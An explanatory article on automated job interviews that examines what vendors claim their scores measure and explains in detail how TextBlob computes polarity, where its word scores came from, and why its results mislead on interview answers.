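# Inferring candidates' traits from speech and sentiment in automated interviews, and the limits of TextBlob polarity scores

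## What automated interviews record and what they claim to infer

An automated interview is a job interview in which software scores the candidate's recorded answers, often with no human interviewer present. In one common form, questions appear on a screen and the candidate records a reply of a minute or two to each. In newer products, the interview is a conversation by chat, voice or video, with follow-up questions.

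Much of this software is meant to assess, as an interviewer would, whether an answer suggests that the candidate can do the job. Some of it also infers an emotion, a personality trait, or emotional intelligence. The crudest method, used by the free programming library TextBlob, looks up the words of the answer in a list that gives each one a fixed positive or negative value. Other systems measure the sound of the voice or are trained on thousands of answers that people have rated. All of them produce a labeled score, which may or may not measure the quality named in the label.

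### Who uses them

Demand for automated interviews is strongest in frontline hiring, campus recruiting and early-career programmes, where one campaign draws hundreds or thousands of applicants, according to *The Rise of the AI Interviewers* (2026) by SHRM, the American association for human-resources staff. Applicants who use AI to write and send applications have increased the volume.

Estimates of how many employers use AI interviews vary widely. Greenhouse, which sells hiring software, polled 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers in five countries. According to Human Resources Director's *Employers turn to AI interviews as AI-driven applications surge* (2026), 52% said they already used structured AI interviews, and 73% either used them or planned to start within a year. A year earlier, Mearian's *Employers are Using AI to Interview You* (2025) reported a finding by the testing company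 TestGorilla that 21% of American organisations used generative AI for at least their initial interviews. Adoption has probably grown since, but the two companies also asked different questions, and both sell to employers.

Of 1,200 American job seekers, 63% had been interviewed by an AI, up 13 percentage points in six months, according to Greenhouse's *63% of Job Seekers Have Faced an AI Interview* (2026). The same survey put the British figure at 47%, according to HR Grapevine's *'Making a bad system worse'* (2026). Seventy per cent of the Americans said nobody had clearly told them beforehand that an AI would evaluate them, and 39% wanted a clear explanation of what it was measuring. Greenhouse's *AI interviews in hiring* (2026) urges employers to provide one. These figures cover all kinds of AI interviews, so they do not show how many of the systems score emotion or personality.

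### From a recorded answer to a recruiter's screen

Suppose a system asks a candidate about a time she dealt with an angry customer, and she replies: "The customer was furious, and honestly it was a terrible week. I was afraid we would lose her. I let her finish, told her what had gone wrong, and then rang her every morning until the spare part finally arrived."

Speech-recognition software first turns the sound into a transcript. Engineers grade such software by its word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words the person spoke. The *2025 Explainability Statement* (2025) from HireVue, a well-known seller of video interviews, claims an average rate below 10% for American English, compared with 15–25% for the rival services the company tested and roughly 5–10% for human typists. The invented answer has 40 words, so a 10% rate would mean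 four errors. Losing "afraid" would matter more than losing "the", because "afraid" is one of the few words in the answer that carry any feeling.

Some recordings yield no usable transcript. HireVue's support pages list low volume, background hum, too few words and a very strong accent among the causes. The company says that when an answer has too little content to score, the system flags it for a human reviewer.

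Next the software computes features, which are simply numbers that describe the answer. Hickman, Bosch and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments*, built research versions of such systems, and their list shows how much a recording offers:

| Source | Examples of features |
|---|---|
| Words | Word count; share of words longer than six letters; frequency of single words and two-word phrases; matches with 70 themed dictionaries |
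| Voice | Pitch; loudness; jitter and shimmer (tiny irregularities in pitch and loudness from one vibration of the vocal cords to the next); length of unvoiced stretches |
| Face | Head position; activity of 19 facial muscle movements |

The invented answer has 40 words, 17.5% of which are longer than six letters. Neither number means much alone. HireVue uses less readable features, produced by a language model that turns each transcribed answer into a list of 768 numbers that depend on the words and their context. The company says its scored interviews ignore the face and tone of voice.

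A scoring model then combines the features into one result, weighting some more than others. The developer sets these weights in advance in a word-list tool, while a trained model derives them from human judgements. HireVue had about 60 trained raters mark recorded answers, with two or three raters per answer. Each of 19 competencies, such as communication or adaptability, has its own five-level scale from "novice" to "expert". The model is trained to reproduce the raters' marks, so anything they habitually overlooked or over-rewarded can affect its scores.

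Finally, HireVue gives the recruiter a report with the candidate's result on each competency and an overall result relative to everyone else who completed the assessment for that job. HireVue's *Explainability Statement* (2026), whose text dates from 2022, includes an example of how recruiters might use these results. They advance candidates who score 67–100% and watch the interviews of those who score 36–66% before deciding. They watch the interviews of those who score 0–33% only "if volumes are insufficient", and then hold or reject the candidates. HireVue stresses that the employer makes every decision, and the employer also sets the thresholds. But the score determines whose recording a person is likely to watch, and nobody may watch the recording of a candidate at the bottom of a large pool.

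How often people check the results of automated interviews is uncertain. ADP (2026), a payroll company, cites a 2025 survey by Resume.org in which 71% of the companies that used AI for interviews said they kept human review, 23% said it depended, and 6% let the process run without it. "Human review" could mean watching the whole interview or glancing at a ranked list.

### Four things a score might stand for

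The tone of the words is a property of the text. In the invented answer, "furious", "terrible", "afraid", "lose" and "wrong" are all negative, and hardly any words are positive. A sentiment tool that counts such words will probably score the answer as negative, and it would do the same if an actor read the lines aloud.

The transcript is weak evidence of what the speaker feels while recording, the passing feelings that psychologists call state affect. The fear in her story may be two years old, and while recording she may be calm, pleased that the story ends well, or nervous about the camera. Her voice may provide more evidence, though nerves about being interviewed would affect it whatever the story.

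A personality trait is a lasting tendency that shows across many situations. The usual scheme is the Big Five: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and openness. A candidate who describes calling a customer every morning may seem conscientious, but this is her own account of a single episode she chose, and her manager may have ordered the calls.

Emotional intelligence, when defined as an ability, is skill at perceiving, understanding and managing emotions. Some models instead define it as a set of self-reported dispositions, which brings it closer to personality. The invented answer uses gloomy vocabulary but offers some evidence of the skill, because the candidate noticed the customer's anger, held back until the customer had finished, and acted in spite of her own fear. An answer such as "I love people, it was a wonderful experience and everyone was happy"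 has a very positive tone but gives no sign that the speaker can read other people's emotions or calm them.

The four are related. Cheerful people may well use more cheerful words, and emotional stability may help people keep their temper. But each link is a factual claim that needs its own evidence, and developers who use the terms interchangeably have not provided it.

Fireflies sells software that transcribes meetings. Its *Candidate Sentiment Analyzer AI Skill* is an add-on that rates candidates from 1 to 5 based on the transcript. The company advertises the result as sentiment, as "overall attitude and tone", as a reading of "emotional cues", and as help in finding candidates who fit the role "emotionally". One number is supposed to cover tone, affect and something close to a lasting disposition, and the product page doesn't explain how a transcript supports all three.

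HireVue is now more careful about what it claims to measure. In a 2026 guide for corporate buyers, it claims that none of its products analyses facial expressions or detects emotion. It says its scored interviews measure competencies, which are not among the four targets. A competency score estimates the mark that trained raters would give the behaviour a candidate describes. The company does claim to measure the Big Five and emotional intelligence, but through short computer games rather than interview answers.

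HireVue used to make broader claims. According to *In re HireVue*, by EPIC, an American privacy group that challenged the company, HireVue once said that its assessments would reveal "psychological traits" and "emotional intelligence", and that it collected data on intonation, inflection and emotions. Facial expressions made up 10–30% of a score. *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening* (Maurer, 2021) reported that the company dropped facial analysis in March 2020, after internal research showed that language analysis had become more predictive.

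In 2021, Hickman and colleagues named HireVue, MyInterview and Yobs as vendors that assess personality. An analyst who compared the current AI interviewers for the research firm Kyle and Co told SHRM that they look alike from a distance but are "fundamentally different products". A buyer therefore has to find out what each product's score is supposed to represent.

### Checking a score against the world

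Researchers answer that question mostly with the correlation coefficient, written r. It expresses how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together. At +1 they lie on a perfect upward line, at 0 they have no straight-line relation, and at −1 one falls exactly as the other rises. In symbols, with x̄ and ȳ for the two averages:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

The table gives invented marks from 1 to 5 for five candidates. The bottom row shows each column's correlation with the software's extraversion score.

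| Candidate | Software: extraversion | Software: second interview | Raters: extraversion | Raters: conscientiousness | Job performance a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| **r with software** | – | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

The 0.8 correlation between the software's marks and the raters' extraversion marks is based on how far each mark lies from its column's average, which is 3 in every column. The software's marks differ from 3 by −1, −2, +1, 0 and +2, and the raters' marks by −2, −1, 0, +1 and +2. Multiplying the pairs gives 2, 2, 0, 0 and 4, which add up to 8. The squared differences in each column add up to 10, and 8 divided by √(10 × 10) is 0.8. With only five people, chance alone could easily produce this correlation, which is why real studies need hundreds.

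HireVue reports an average correlation (r) of 0.69 between its scores and expert ratings, over 99,411 rated answers. Squaring r gives the share of variation that the two have in common, which is about 0.48, or a little under half.

A score has to be reliable before it can be valid. Test-retest reliability measures how well scores agree when the same people take the interview twice. In the table it is 0.6, and candidate A moves from 2 to 4 despite being the same person. Interviews tend to have low test-retest reliability. Hickman and colleagues cite a study of 2,060 people in which scores from interviews a year apart correlated at only 0.26 to 0.35, while personality questionnaires given six years apart reached 0.63 to 0.83. People practise, feel more or less anxious, or tell another story the second time. In standard test theory, a score's correlation with anything else cannot exceed the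 square root of its reliability, so a reliability of 0.35 limits that correlation to about 0.59. HireVue advertises that its models are "completely consistent", and a fixed model does apply the same rule to every transcript, but the candidate may still give a different answer next month.

Convergent validity is agreement with other measures of the same construct, the attribute the test is meant to measure. The correlation of 0.8 between the software and the raters looks good. In the next column, however, the software's "extraversion" score correlates at 0.9 with the raters' marks for conscientiousness, although the raters' own marks for the two traits correlate at just 0.5. The score fails on discriminant validity because it does not keep extraversion separate from another trait. The software may give higher scores to long or fluent answers, which make a candidate look good on every trait.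 A seller who published only the 0.8 would mislead buyers even though the figure is accurate.

An employer cares most about criterion validity, the correlation between scores and an outcome that matters, such as job performance. In the table this correlation is 0.2, which means the scores account for 4% of the variation in the outcome. That can still be useful to a company that picks hundreds of people from many thousands, but a recruiter can learn very little from it about candidate C, who scored 4 and turned out to be the weakest worker of the five. HireVue's 0.69 is convergent rather than criterion evidence, because it measures agreement with people who rated the same answers. A model could match those raters perfectly and still predict performance no better than they do. Academic work has often lacked a test against job performance too. Hickman and colleagues checked their personality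 scores against grades and admission tests but not against performance at work, a limitation that SIOP, the American society of industrial psychologists, singled out in its summary of the study.

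## How TextBlob turns an answer into a polarity score

TextBlob is a free Python library that the engineer Steven Loria has developed since 2013. It gives a text a polarity score from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive) and a subjectivity score from 0 (factual) to 1 (opinionated). TextBlob calculates polarity by averaging fixed scores for the words it recognises, and the subjectivity score does not affect the result.

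TextBlob contains two programs for scoring sentiment. Its *API Reference* lists PatternAnalyzer as the default, so developers get that one unless they choose the other. Moro writes in *Counting Feeling*, a close reading of the code, that most users will never try the alternative. PatternAnalyzer takes its word list unchanged, and its rules almost unchanged, from Pattern, a Python package that De Smedt and Daelemans (2012) introduced in *Pattern for Python*.

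### The calculation

PatternAnalyzer first splits the text into words and punctuation marks and converts them to lower case. It splits contractions, so "wasn't" becomes "was" and "n't". Then it looks up each word in the lexicon. A word's entry gives its polarity and its intensity, a multiplier that applies only when the word modifies another, as "very" does.

The program groups what it recognises into chunks. A chunk is one recognised word plus any modifier or negation that the program attaches to it. *How to calculate sentiment value in TextBlob library?*, an online guide to the code, sets out the rules one by one. Belay (2024), in *Network and Sentiment Analysis of Enron Emails*, works them through for "great", which has a polarity of 0.8:

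| Chunk | Calculation | Polarity |
|---|---|---|
| great | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| very great | 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04, cut to the maximum of 1 | 1.0 |
| not great | 0.8 × −0.5 | −0.4 |
| not very great | 0.8 ÷ 1.3 × −0.5 | −0.31 |

TextBlob recognizes only four negations: "no", "not", "never" and "n't". Each reverses the score and halves it because, according to a comment in the code, "not good" means slightly bad and "not bad" means slightly good. When "not" comes before "very", TextBlob divides by the intensity of "very" instead of multiplying by it, so "not very great" scores as less negative than "not great".

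The polarity of the whole answer is the plain average of its chunks:

polarity = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ) / k

Here k is the number of recognised chunks. For each chunk, s is the word's own score and i is the intensity of its modifier, or 1 if it has none. Each p equals s × i, or −0.5 × s ÷ i if the chunk begins with a negation. The program keeps s × i and s ÷ i between −1 and +1. If k is 0, it returns 0.

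TextBlob's code leaves unrecognised words out of the average, so they don't count towards k, although Belay writes that they get a value of zero. If "happy" (0.8) is the only recognised word in a ten-word sentence, the sentence scores 0.8, whereas it would score 0.08 if the other nine words counted as zeros.

Averaging also means that the number of positive words hardly affects the score. If "happy" is the only word TextBlob scores in a two-minute answer, the answer gets 0.8 whether the candidate says it once or ten times. Adding a weaker positive word can even lower the score. "I was happy to help" gets 0.8, while "I was happy and able to help" gets 0.65, because "able" scores only 0.5.

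### Where the word scores came from

TextBlob's polarity scores began as ratings of adjectives from Dutch book reviews. For *“Vreselijk mooi!” (terribly beautiful)*, De Smedt and Daelemans collected 14,000 reviews from an online shop and took the 1,100 most frequent adjectives. Seven native Dutch speakers (the two researchers, four linguistics students and an art student) scored every sense of each adjective for polarity, subjectivity and intensity. Each sense's score is the average of the seven ratings.

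The seven raters agreed fairly well on whether a word was positive, neutral or negative, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.63 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They agreed less on exactly how positive or negative a word was, with a kappa of 0.47. A score such as 0.8 therefore looks more exact than the raters' agreement justifies.

After some cleaning, 1,044 adjectives remained, and the researchers used two methods to spread their scores to other words. One compared adjectives by the nouns they came before in three million words of Dutch news text. Adjectives that share nouns tend to be related in meaning, and the nearest neighbours of "fantastic" included "great", "beautiful" and "excellent". But opposites also share nouns (a holiday can be fantastic or horrible), so two people chose by hand which neighbours should inherit a score. This added 2,077 adjectives.

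The other method used Cornetto, a database that links Dutch words to their synonyms and opposites. It gave each word's score to its synonyms and the reverse score to its opposites. Three rounds of this added another 2,286 adjectives to the list.

Cornetto also has links to WordNet, a similar database of English, and the researchers used these to transfer the scores to English words. For example, "bright" received the score of the Dutch "briljant". But only 32% of the 1,000 most frequent adjectives in a sample of English film reviews overlapped with the frequent Dutch ones, and the first results were poor. One person then scored 560 common English adjectives, in 1,643 senses, by hand. The scores for many of the most common English words may therefore reflect one person's opinion.

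Moro counts 2,918 entries in the English file that TextBlob uses. A copy, *en-sentiment.xml*, is public in the archive of the Linux distribution Debian. Nearly all the entries are adjectives, with a few nouns, verbs and exclamations such as "hate", "happiness" and "grr". According to the file's header, a reliability of 1.0 means that a person gave the score, and 0.7 means that the software inferred it. Most entries have a reliability of 0.8 or 0.9, which the header doesn't explain, so a user often can't tell where a score came from.

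Some of the inherited scores are odd. "Airheaded" has a polarity of +0.5, and "hazardous", defined as "involving risk or danger", has +0.6. The number for "hazardous" in the Dutch database directly follows that for "adventurous" (+0.5), which suggests that the scores for these two words come from one Dutch word with two senses.

Many words have several entries, so the file contains far fewer than 2,918 different words, but the online guide found 2,860 words in memory after TextBlob had loaded it. The extra words are probably adverbs. Pattern's own loading code, in Debian's *__init__.py*, gives "terribly" the score of "terrible", and TextBlob seems to do the same. If so, "honestly" gets the +0.6 score of "honest". In the earlier example of the candidate with the angry customer, "honestly" is only a filler, but its score would cancel out the −0.6 for "afraid".

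The rules have been tested mostly on reviews. In *Is there a way to improve the existing sentiment analysis?* (punforgettable, 2015), a user on Pattern's forum remarked that TextBlob seemed to give better scores than Pattern and asked how to improve Pattern's scoring. De Smedt replied that he could not be sure TextBlob still used the same rules, and that "seems better" proves little without thousands of human judgements to compare with. He had tested Pattern on book and film reviews, and he warned that a method that works on one kind of text may not work well on another. Job interviews differ from reviews in that candidates are usually telling a story in which something went wrong, rather than giving an opinion of a product.

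### Several senses, one score

The Dutch annotators scored each sense of a word separately, but TextBlob averages those scores before it processes any answers. Belay lists four entries for "great": 1.0 for "very good", 1.0 for "of major significance", 0.4 for "relatively large" and 0.8 for "remarkable". TextBlob uses their average, 0.8, for every occurrence of the word. In "a great number of complaints", "great" describes only size, but it still counts as 0.8.

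If a word can be more than one part of speech, the program averages the scores of its senses within each part of speech and then averages the results. "Hollow" scores −0.2 as an adjective and 0 in both of its senses as a noun, so its overall score is −0.1. Pattern can use grammatical tags to choose between the adjective and noun scores, but TextBlob passes it the words without tags.

The merging produces strange values for some words that candidates are likely to use:

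| Word | Entries in the file | Score used |
|---|---|---|
| honest | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| able | four entries, all +0.5 | +0.5 |
| ambitious | +0.5 (wanting success); 0 (demanding) | +0.25 |
| active | +0.2, −0.2 and −0.4, all with the same definition | −0.13 |
| humble | −0.2 (low in station or quality) | −0.2 |
| anxious | 0 (eager); −0.5 (worried) | −0.25 |
| hard | twelve entries, from −1.0 to +0.5 | −0.29 |
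| helpful, adaptable, accountable, analytical | none | skipped |

TextBlob's lexicon lists twelve senses of "hard", including dried-out food, strong drink and a type of consonant. A candidate who says "I worked hard" scores −0.29, while one who says "I was helpful and adaptable" scores 0 because neither adjective is in the lexicon.

### Interview sentences worked by hand

The sentences below are invented. The scores for "angry" (−0.5 in all three of its senses) and "happy" (0.8) come from Debian's copy of the file. The score for "other" (−0.125) comes from the online guide's sample output. The calculations assume that TextBlob recognises none of the remaining words.

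| Sentence | Chunks | Polarity |
|---|---|---|
| I was not great at listening to other people. | not great −0.4; other −0.125 | −0.26 |
| I was not angry. | not angry +0.25 | +0.25 |
| I did not get angry. | angry −0.5 | −0.5 |
| I am not a happy person. | not happy −0.4 | −0.4 |
| I am not an angry person. | angry −0.5 | −0.5 |
| I was happy, not angry. | happy +0.8; not angry +0.25 | +0.53 |
| I was angry, not happy. | angry −0.5; not happy −0.4 | −0.45 |

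The candidate admits a weakness in the first sentence, so a negative score seems reasonable. But about a quarter of the total comes from the word "other", which has nothing to do with the candidate's listening. Without it, the sentence would score −0.4.

TextBlob misscores "I did not get angry" because of the word "get". After a negation, it reverses the polarity of the next recognised word, but it drops the negation if an unrecognised word of two or more letters comes first. "Get" is such a word, so "angry" counts in full and the sentence scores the same as "I got angry", even though the candidate is describing self-control.

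One-letter words don't have this effect, because the programmers wanted "not a good" to work. They made no such allowance for "an", so TextBlob applies the negation in "not a happy person" but not in "not an angry person". "Not at all happy" should likewise score +0.8, the same as "happy", because "at" cancels the "not".

Punctuation marks are one character long too, so a negation before one can wrongly apply to a word after it. If an interviewer asks whether the candidate minded staying late and the candidate answers "No, happy to help," the program skips the comma, attaches "no" to "happy" and returns −0.4. A full stop wouldn't prevent this, because the program joins the sentences together before it applies its rules.

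English also has many negative words besides the four on the list. "Nobody was angry" and "I was hardly angry" should both score −0.5.

In Moro's simpler example, "I love those who hate me" and "I hate those who love me" both score −0.15. "Hate" has −0.8 in the file, so "love" must have +0.5 for the two to average −0.15. The average is the same in either order, so the score doesn't reflect who loves whom.

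Word order affects a TextBlob score only when it changes which word a modifier or negation attaches to. The last two sentences in the table contain the same five words, but their scores differ by almost a full point because "not" attaches to a different word in each. Moro's conclusion that word order is irrelevant to TextBlob therefore goes slightly too far. The order of events, however, doesn't affect the score, so an answer that begins with a terrible week and ends with a happy customer gets the same score as one with the two in reverse order.

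### What a score of zero means

A polarity of 0.0 looks like a finding that the answer was neutral. It can arise in at least two other ways.

"I was able to help an angry customer" scores 0 because "able" (+0.5) and "angry" (−0.5) cancel out. "I apologised and helped her" also scores 0, but because the file has no entry for any of its five words. A human interviewer would probably count both sentences in the candidate's favour.

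Recognised words with a score of 0 count towards k, unlike unrecognised words. "Academic" is in the file with a polarity of 0, so adding it to a positive answer lowers the average. "I was happy with my results" scores 0.8 if "happy" is the only recognised word, and "I was happy with my academic results" scores 0.4, although the second candidate is no less happy.

A developer can tell a mixed answer from an unread one with TextBlob's sentiment_assessments option, which lists every chunk with its score. An empty list means that TextBlob recognised nothing in the answer. The option is off by default, which Moro thinks makes the output cleaner but also makes it look more objective than it is. An employer who sees only the final number cannot tell the two kinds of answer apart. If the developer then ranks candidates by polarity, everyone with an unread answer lands in the middle, above those who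 used the word "hard" and below those who said "great".

### What transcription removes

Several of Pattern's rules are for typed messages. An exclamation mark multiplies the score of the most recent chunk by 1.25, so "I was happy!" gets the maximum of 1.0. A smiling emoticon adds a chunk worth +0.5, and a frowning one adds a chunk worth −0.75. An exclamation mark in brackets marks irony and adds a chunk worth 0, which pulls the average towards neutral.

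These rules will seldom apply to a recorded answer, because speech contains no emoticons. Exclamation marks appear only if the transcription software adds them, and then they reflect an estimate of how the sentence sounded. Similarly, "haha" is in the lexicon at +0.2, but a laugh counts only if the software transcribes it as a word.

TextBlob receives only the text, so it can't use the sound of the speaker's voice, which might replace some of these cues. "Oh, great" scores +0.8 whether the speaker is sincere or sarcastic. De Smedt named sarcasm as a typical problem in his forum reply, and a transcript contains even fewer cues than a typed message does.

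Transcription can also introduce errors. If the software misses the word "not" in "I was not angry", the score moves from +0.25 to −0.5.

The shape of an apostrophe can change the polarity score. De Smedt's *Source code for _pattern.text*, written for Pattern in 2014 and included in TextBlob's German extension, splits "n't" from a word only if the apostrophe is straight. Given "I wasn't happy" with a straight apostrophe, the code finds the negation and returns −0.4. With a curly apostrophe, it breaks "wasn't" into "wasn", an apostrophe and "t", finds no negation, and should return +0.8. A developer can prevent this by converting curly apostrophes to straight ones first.

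VADER, another free word-list tool, handles some of these cases better. Its developers wrote its rules for social media after studying 800 tweets they had selected using Pattern's sentiment scores. VADER looks for a negation up to three words back, so it reverses "angry" in "I did not get angry". It gives more weight to what follows "but" than to what precedes it, which suits a story that starts badly and ends well. PatternAnalyzer has no rule for "but". VADER also adds up the word scores before scaling the total to between −1 and +1, so a second positive word raises the result instead of diluting it. But its rules for exclamation marks and capital letters are as little use on a transcript as Pattern's, and it also starts from a fixed score for each word.

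### The optional analyzer trained on film reviews

TextBlob's alternative, NaiveBayesAnalyzer, has no hand-scored list. TextBlob's source code shows that it learns from a collection of film reviews already sorted into positive and negative ones. The collection, by the researchers Pang and Lee, has 1,000 of each. The program notes which words occur in each kind of review, and then estimates the probability that a new text belongs with the positive ones:

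P(positive | words) = P(positive) × ∏P(word | positive) / [P(positive) × ∏P(word | positive) + P(negative) × ∏P(word | negative)]

The symbol ∏ means that the program multiplies the probabilities of all the words. The method is "naive" because this multiplication treats each word as independent of the others. NaiveBayesAnalyzer ignores words of fewer than three letters, including "no". It records only whether a word is present, not how often or where it appears, so "I was happy, not angry" and "I was angry, not happy" get the same result.

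The output is a label, positive or negative, and two probabilities, which measure confidence in the label, not polarity. Suppose an answer contains ten words, each 1.6 times as common in positive reviews as in negative ones. None of them is strongly positive, but 1.6 to the tenth power is about 110, so the odds are 110 to 1 and the program reports a probability of 0.99. Long answers therefore push the probabilities towards 0 or 1 even if their tone is mild.

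Moro ran the opening sentence of his essay, a dry definition of sentiment analysis, through both programs. PatternAnalyzer returned 0.0 because it recognised none of the words. NaiveBayesAnalyzer returned a 99% probability that the sentence was positive, which puzzled Moro because he saw nothing positive in it. A candidate's similarly dry answer about accounting software could be rated neutral or almost certainly positive, depending on which program the developer chose.

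## How accurate word-list sentiment scores are

The usual accuracy figure for TextBlob's word list, about 75%, comes from film reviews. According to Constant's *pattern elements*, workshop notes on the Pattern package, Pattern's English lexicon correctly classified 75% of Pang and Lee's reviews as positive or negative. De Smedt gave the same round figure in *Assigning a polarity or a strength to subjective expressions* (SANKAR N, 2013), a thread on Pattern's forum.

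Half of the 2,000 reviews are positive, so someone who tossed a coin for each would get about 1,000 right. Pattern got about 1,500. On the kappa scale, that is halfway between chance and perfect agreement:

kappa = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.75 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.5

Other accuracy figures also need to be corrected for chance agreement. *Sentiment Analysis of Acceptance TVET Online Courses on the Skill Academy App* compared the labels of VADER, the other free word-list tool, with the star ratings that users gave an education app. The two matched in 80.55% of cases, but kappa was only 0.53, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 58% agreement.

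This kind of tool is suited to reviews. De Smedt told the forum that Pattern's lexicons focus on adjectives that are common in product reviews. Candidates mostly tell stories, and a reader might well label an answer neutral or mixed, but the film-review test didn't allow those labels.

*Fabla*, a study that compared spoken diaries with typed ones, found that people used negations and words with a positive or negative tone at different rates when speaking than when typing, and that the size of the difference depended on the question. An accuracy figure for one interview question may therefore not hold for another, let alone for film reviews.

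### Tests on other kinds of text

In *The Promise of Large Language Models in Digital Health*, Li, Karampatakis and colleagues (2025) tested TextBlob on text closer to a candidate's story, namely posts in online communities for people with asthma and other lung diseases. Five experts labelled 200 posts from each of two communities as positive, neutral or negative, and the researchers treated the majority label as correct.

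The published results for the asthma community imply that TextBlob got 104 of the 200 posts right, or 52%. A program that called every post positive would have got 105 right. TextBlob recognised only 18 of the 54 negative posts. VADER reached 60%, and the large language models reached 81–88%. The comparison favoured the language models somewhat, because Li and colleagues put the experts' labelling rules into the prompt, while TextBlob had only its word list.

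TextBlob did even worse on tweets about mpox. *Evaluating automatic annotation of lexicon-based models for stance detection of M-pox tweets* found that it matched hand labels in three categories only 40% of the time, compared with 50% for VADER. But those labels recorded stance, the writer's attitude to the subject, and a person can support something in negative language. An employer who reads polarity as enthusiasm for the job is also using sentiment to measure stance.

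Sentiment tools also disagree with one another. *The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)* (Hemmatian, Hadjarab and colleagues, 2026) compares three of them on the same 60,551 Reddit posts about social groups. TextBlob labelled 20.3% of the posts negative, VADER 35.1%, and Stanza, which uses a neural network, 64.0%. These posts have no hand labels, so we can't tell which figure is closest to the truth. Correcting for each tool's general leaning towards positive or negative hardly improved the agreement, so the tools also ranked individual posts differently. An employer who replaced TextBlob with another tool would probably get a different order of candidates.

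In *Sentiment Matters*, Guo, Burke and Griggs (2025) compared TextBlob with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, on conversations between people and a simulated assistant for a self-driving car. Fifty people each chatted with four versions of the assistant and, after each of the 200 conversations, rated how positive its replies had been. TextBlob and GPT-4o-mini then scored every reply. To get one number per conversation, the researchers tried the lowest, highest, average, median and most common score.

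TextBlob's average polarity had a correlation of 0.089 with the users' ratings, too weak to distinguish from chance. The language model's strongest correlation was 0.199, using the lowest score in each conversation. Both are rank correlations, which compare the order of the conversations instead of the raw scores. Squared, they account for about 0.8% and 4% of the variation in rank.

The evidence for the language model's lead is weaker than it appears. The reported significance levels show whether each correlation differs from zero, not whether the two correlations differ from each other, and three of the model's five summaries did no better than chance. The participants also rated the machine's replies rather than their own feelings, so the study gives no evidence that either tool can detect how a speaker feels.

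### Where the errors come from

The interview sentences below are invented. Their scores follow from TextBlob's rules and lexicon, assuming it recognises only the words that the last column lists as scored.

| Cause | Sentence | Polarity | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing words | I reassured her, and she thanked me. | 0 | TextBlob recognises nothing |
| Change of domain | I replaced forty hard drives. | −0.29 | "Hard" scores as a criticism but is part of a technical term |
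| Negation | I have never been angry with a colleague. | −0.5 | "Been" separates "never" from "angry", which scores in full |
| Irony | The fire alarm interrupted my pitch, which was a great start. | +0.8 | "Great" scores as praise but means the opposite |
| Mixed feelings | I was afraid to take the job and happy that I did. | +0.1 | "Afraid" and "happy" nearly cancel out |
| Negative subject described calmly | My job was to phone angry customers. | −0.5 | "Angry" scores against the candidate but describes the customers |

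A longer word list would miss fewer words but create more errors of the second kind. Keeman (2026), in *AIPsy-Affect*, ran VADER on short texts written without any words for the emotions they were meant to evoke. VADER still gave strong scores to 441 words. None of them named an emotion, and the most frequent included "hand", "block" and "clean". In an interview, a warehouse worker or a nurse would use such words just to describe the job.

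Negation and double meanings cause errors in real interviews too. Chen (2026), in *When Certainty Is an Artifact*, studied transcripts of 85 interviews with four public figures, including the investor Ray Dalio. A keyword list for detecting certainty flagged 547 of Dalio's sentences. A language model given the full sentences classified 223 of them (40.8%) as hedged or neutral. In one, Dalio said he could be relatively confident of some things "but never absolutely totally confident", and the keyword list counted "never" and "absolutely" as signs of certainty. In another, it counted the "certain" in "a certain body".

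Chen measured certainty instead of polarity. Nobody checked the language model's labels by hand, so 40.8% is a rate of disagreement, and the true error rate could be higher or lower. But the material resembles a candidate's answers more than film reviews do, and the quoted examples are clear mistakes.

The errors also depended on the topic. By keyword count, Dalio sounded more certain in the months when he was more negative, with a correlation of 0.851. With the language model's labels, the correlation fell to 0.206, which could be due to chance. Chen attributes this to people using words such as "never" and "absolutely" when they discuss serious subjects, whether or not they are sure. A longer transcript wouldn't remove this error.

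Irony is probably rare among candidates who want to sound keen, so it may matter least of the six. Mixed feelings are a bigger problem. Li and colleagues note that people in health communities often express gratitude, anxiety and frustration in one post. They counted any score between −0.1 and +0.1 as neutral. Of the 36 asthma posts that TextBlob placed in that range, the experts had labelled 25 positive or negative. Some of these 25 may have contained positive and negative words that cancelled out, and others few words that TextBlob recognised.

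The last row of the table matters most for job interviews, because interviewers ask about conflicts, complaints and failures. A candidate who answers such a question properly has to use negative words, and so gets a lower score than one who avoids it with a cheerful generality.

Conversely, a story can be full of feeling without containing any emotional words. Keeman, a clinical psychologist, wrote 192 such stories, each meant to evoke one of eight emotions. In one, a father discovers that his daughter's college fund is empty and finds his brother's signature on the withdrawal form. The median VADER score had the wrong sign for six of the eight emotions. For example, it was slightly positive for the stories of rage (+0.04) and negative for those of admiration (−0.19).

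Keeman had used VADER to find and remove telltale emotion words from the stories, so VADER was bound to have trouble scoring them. We can't infer from these stories how often real speakers leave such words out. But people in some jobs learn to describe terrible events in calm language, and if a paramedic did so in an interview, there would be few words for a word list to score.

### Short answers and unstable averages

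A TextBlob score is an average, so a single word can change it more when the answer contains few recognised words. Suppose three recognised words average +0.3, and the candidate then says "angry" (−0.5). The score falls to +0.1. If thirty recognised words with the same average had come before "angry", the score would have fallen only to +0.27.

Statisticians describe this instability with the standard error, the typical distance between an average and the value it would settle at if the candidate kept talking in the same way:

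standard error = σ / √k

Here σ is the standard deviation of the word scores, a measure of how widely they scatter, and k is the number of recognised words or phrases. If σ is 0.4, the standard error is 0.2 for an answer with four recognised words and 0.1 for one with sixteen, so halving the error takes four times as many words. The formula assumes that the words are independent, but words in a single story tend to share a topic, so real scores are probably less stable than these figures suggest.

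Very short answers may contain no recognised words. If one word in twenty is in the lexicon, an answer of n words has a 0.95 to the power n chance of containing none, which is 36% for a 20-word answer and 0.6% for a 100-word answer. An employer who ranks candidates by polarity will therefore tend to find the shortest answers at the top, at the bottom and at exactly zero, whatever the candidates are like.

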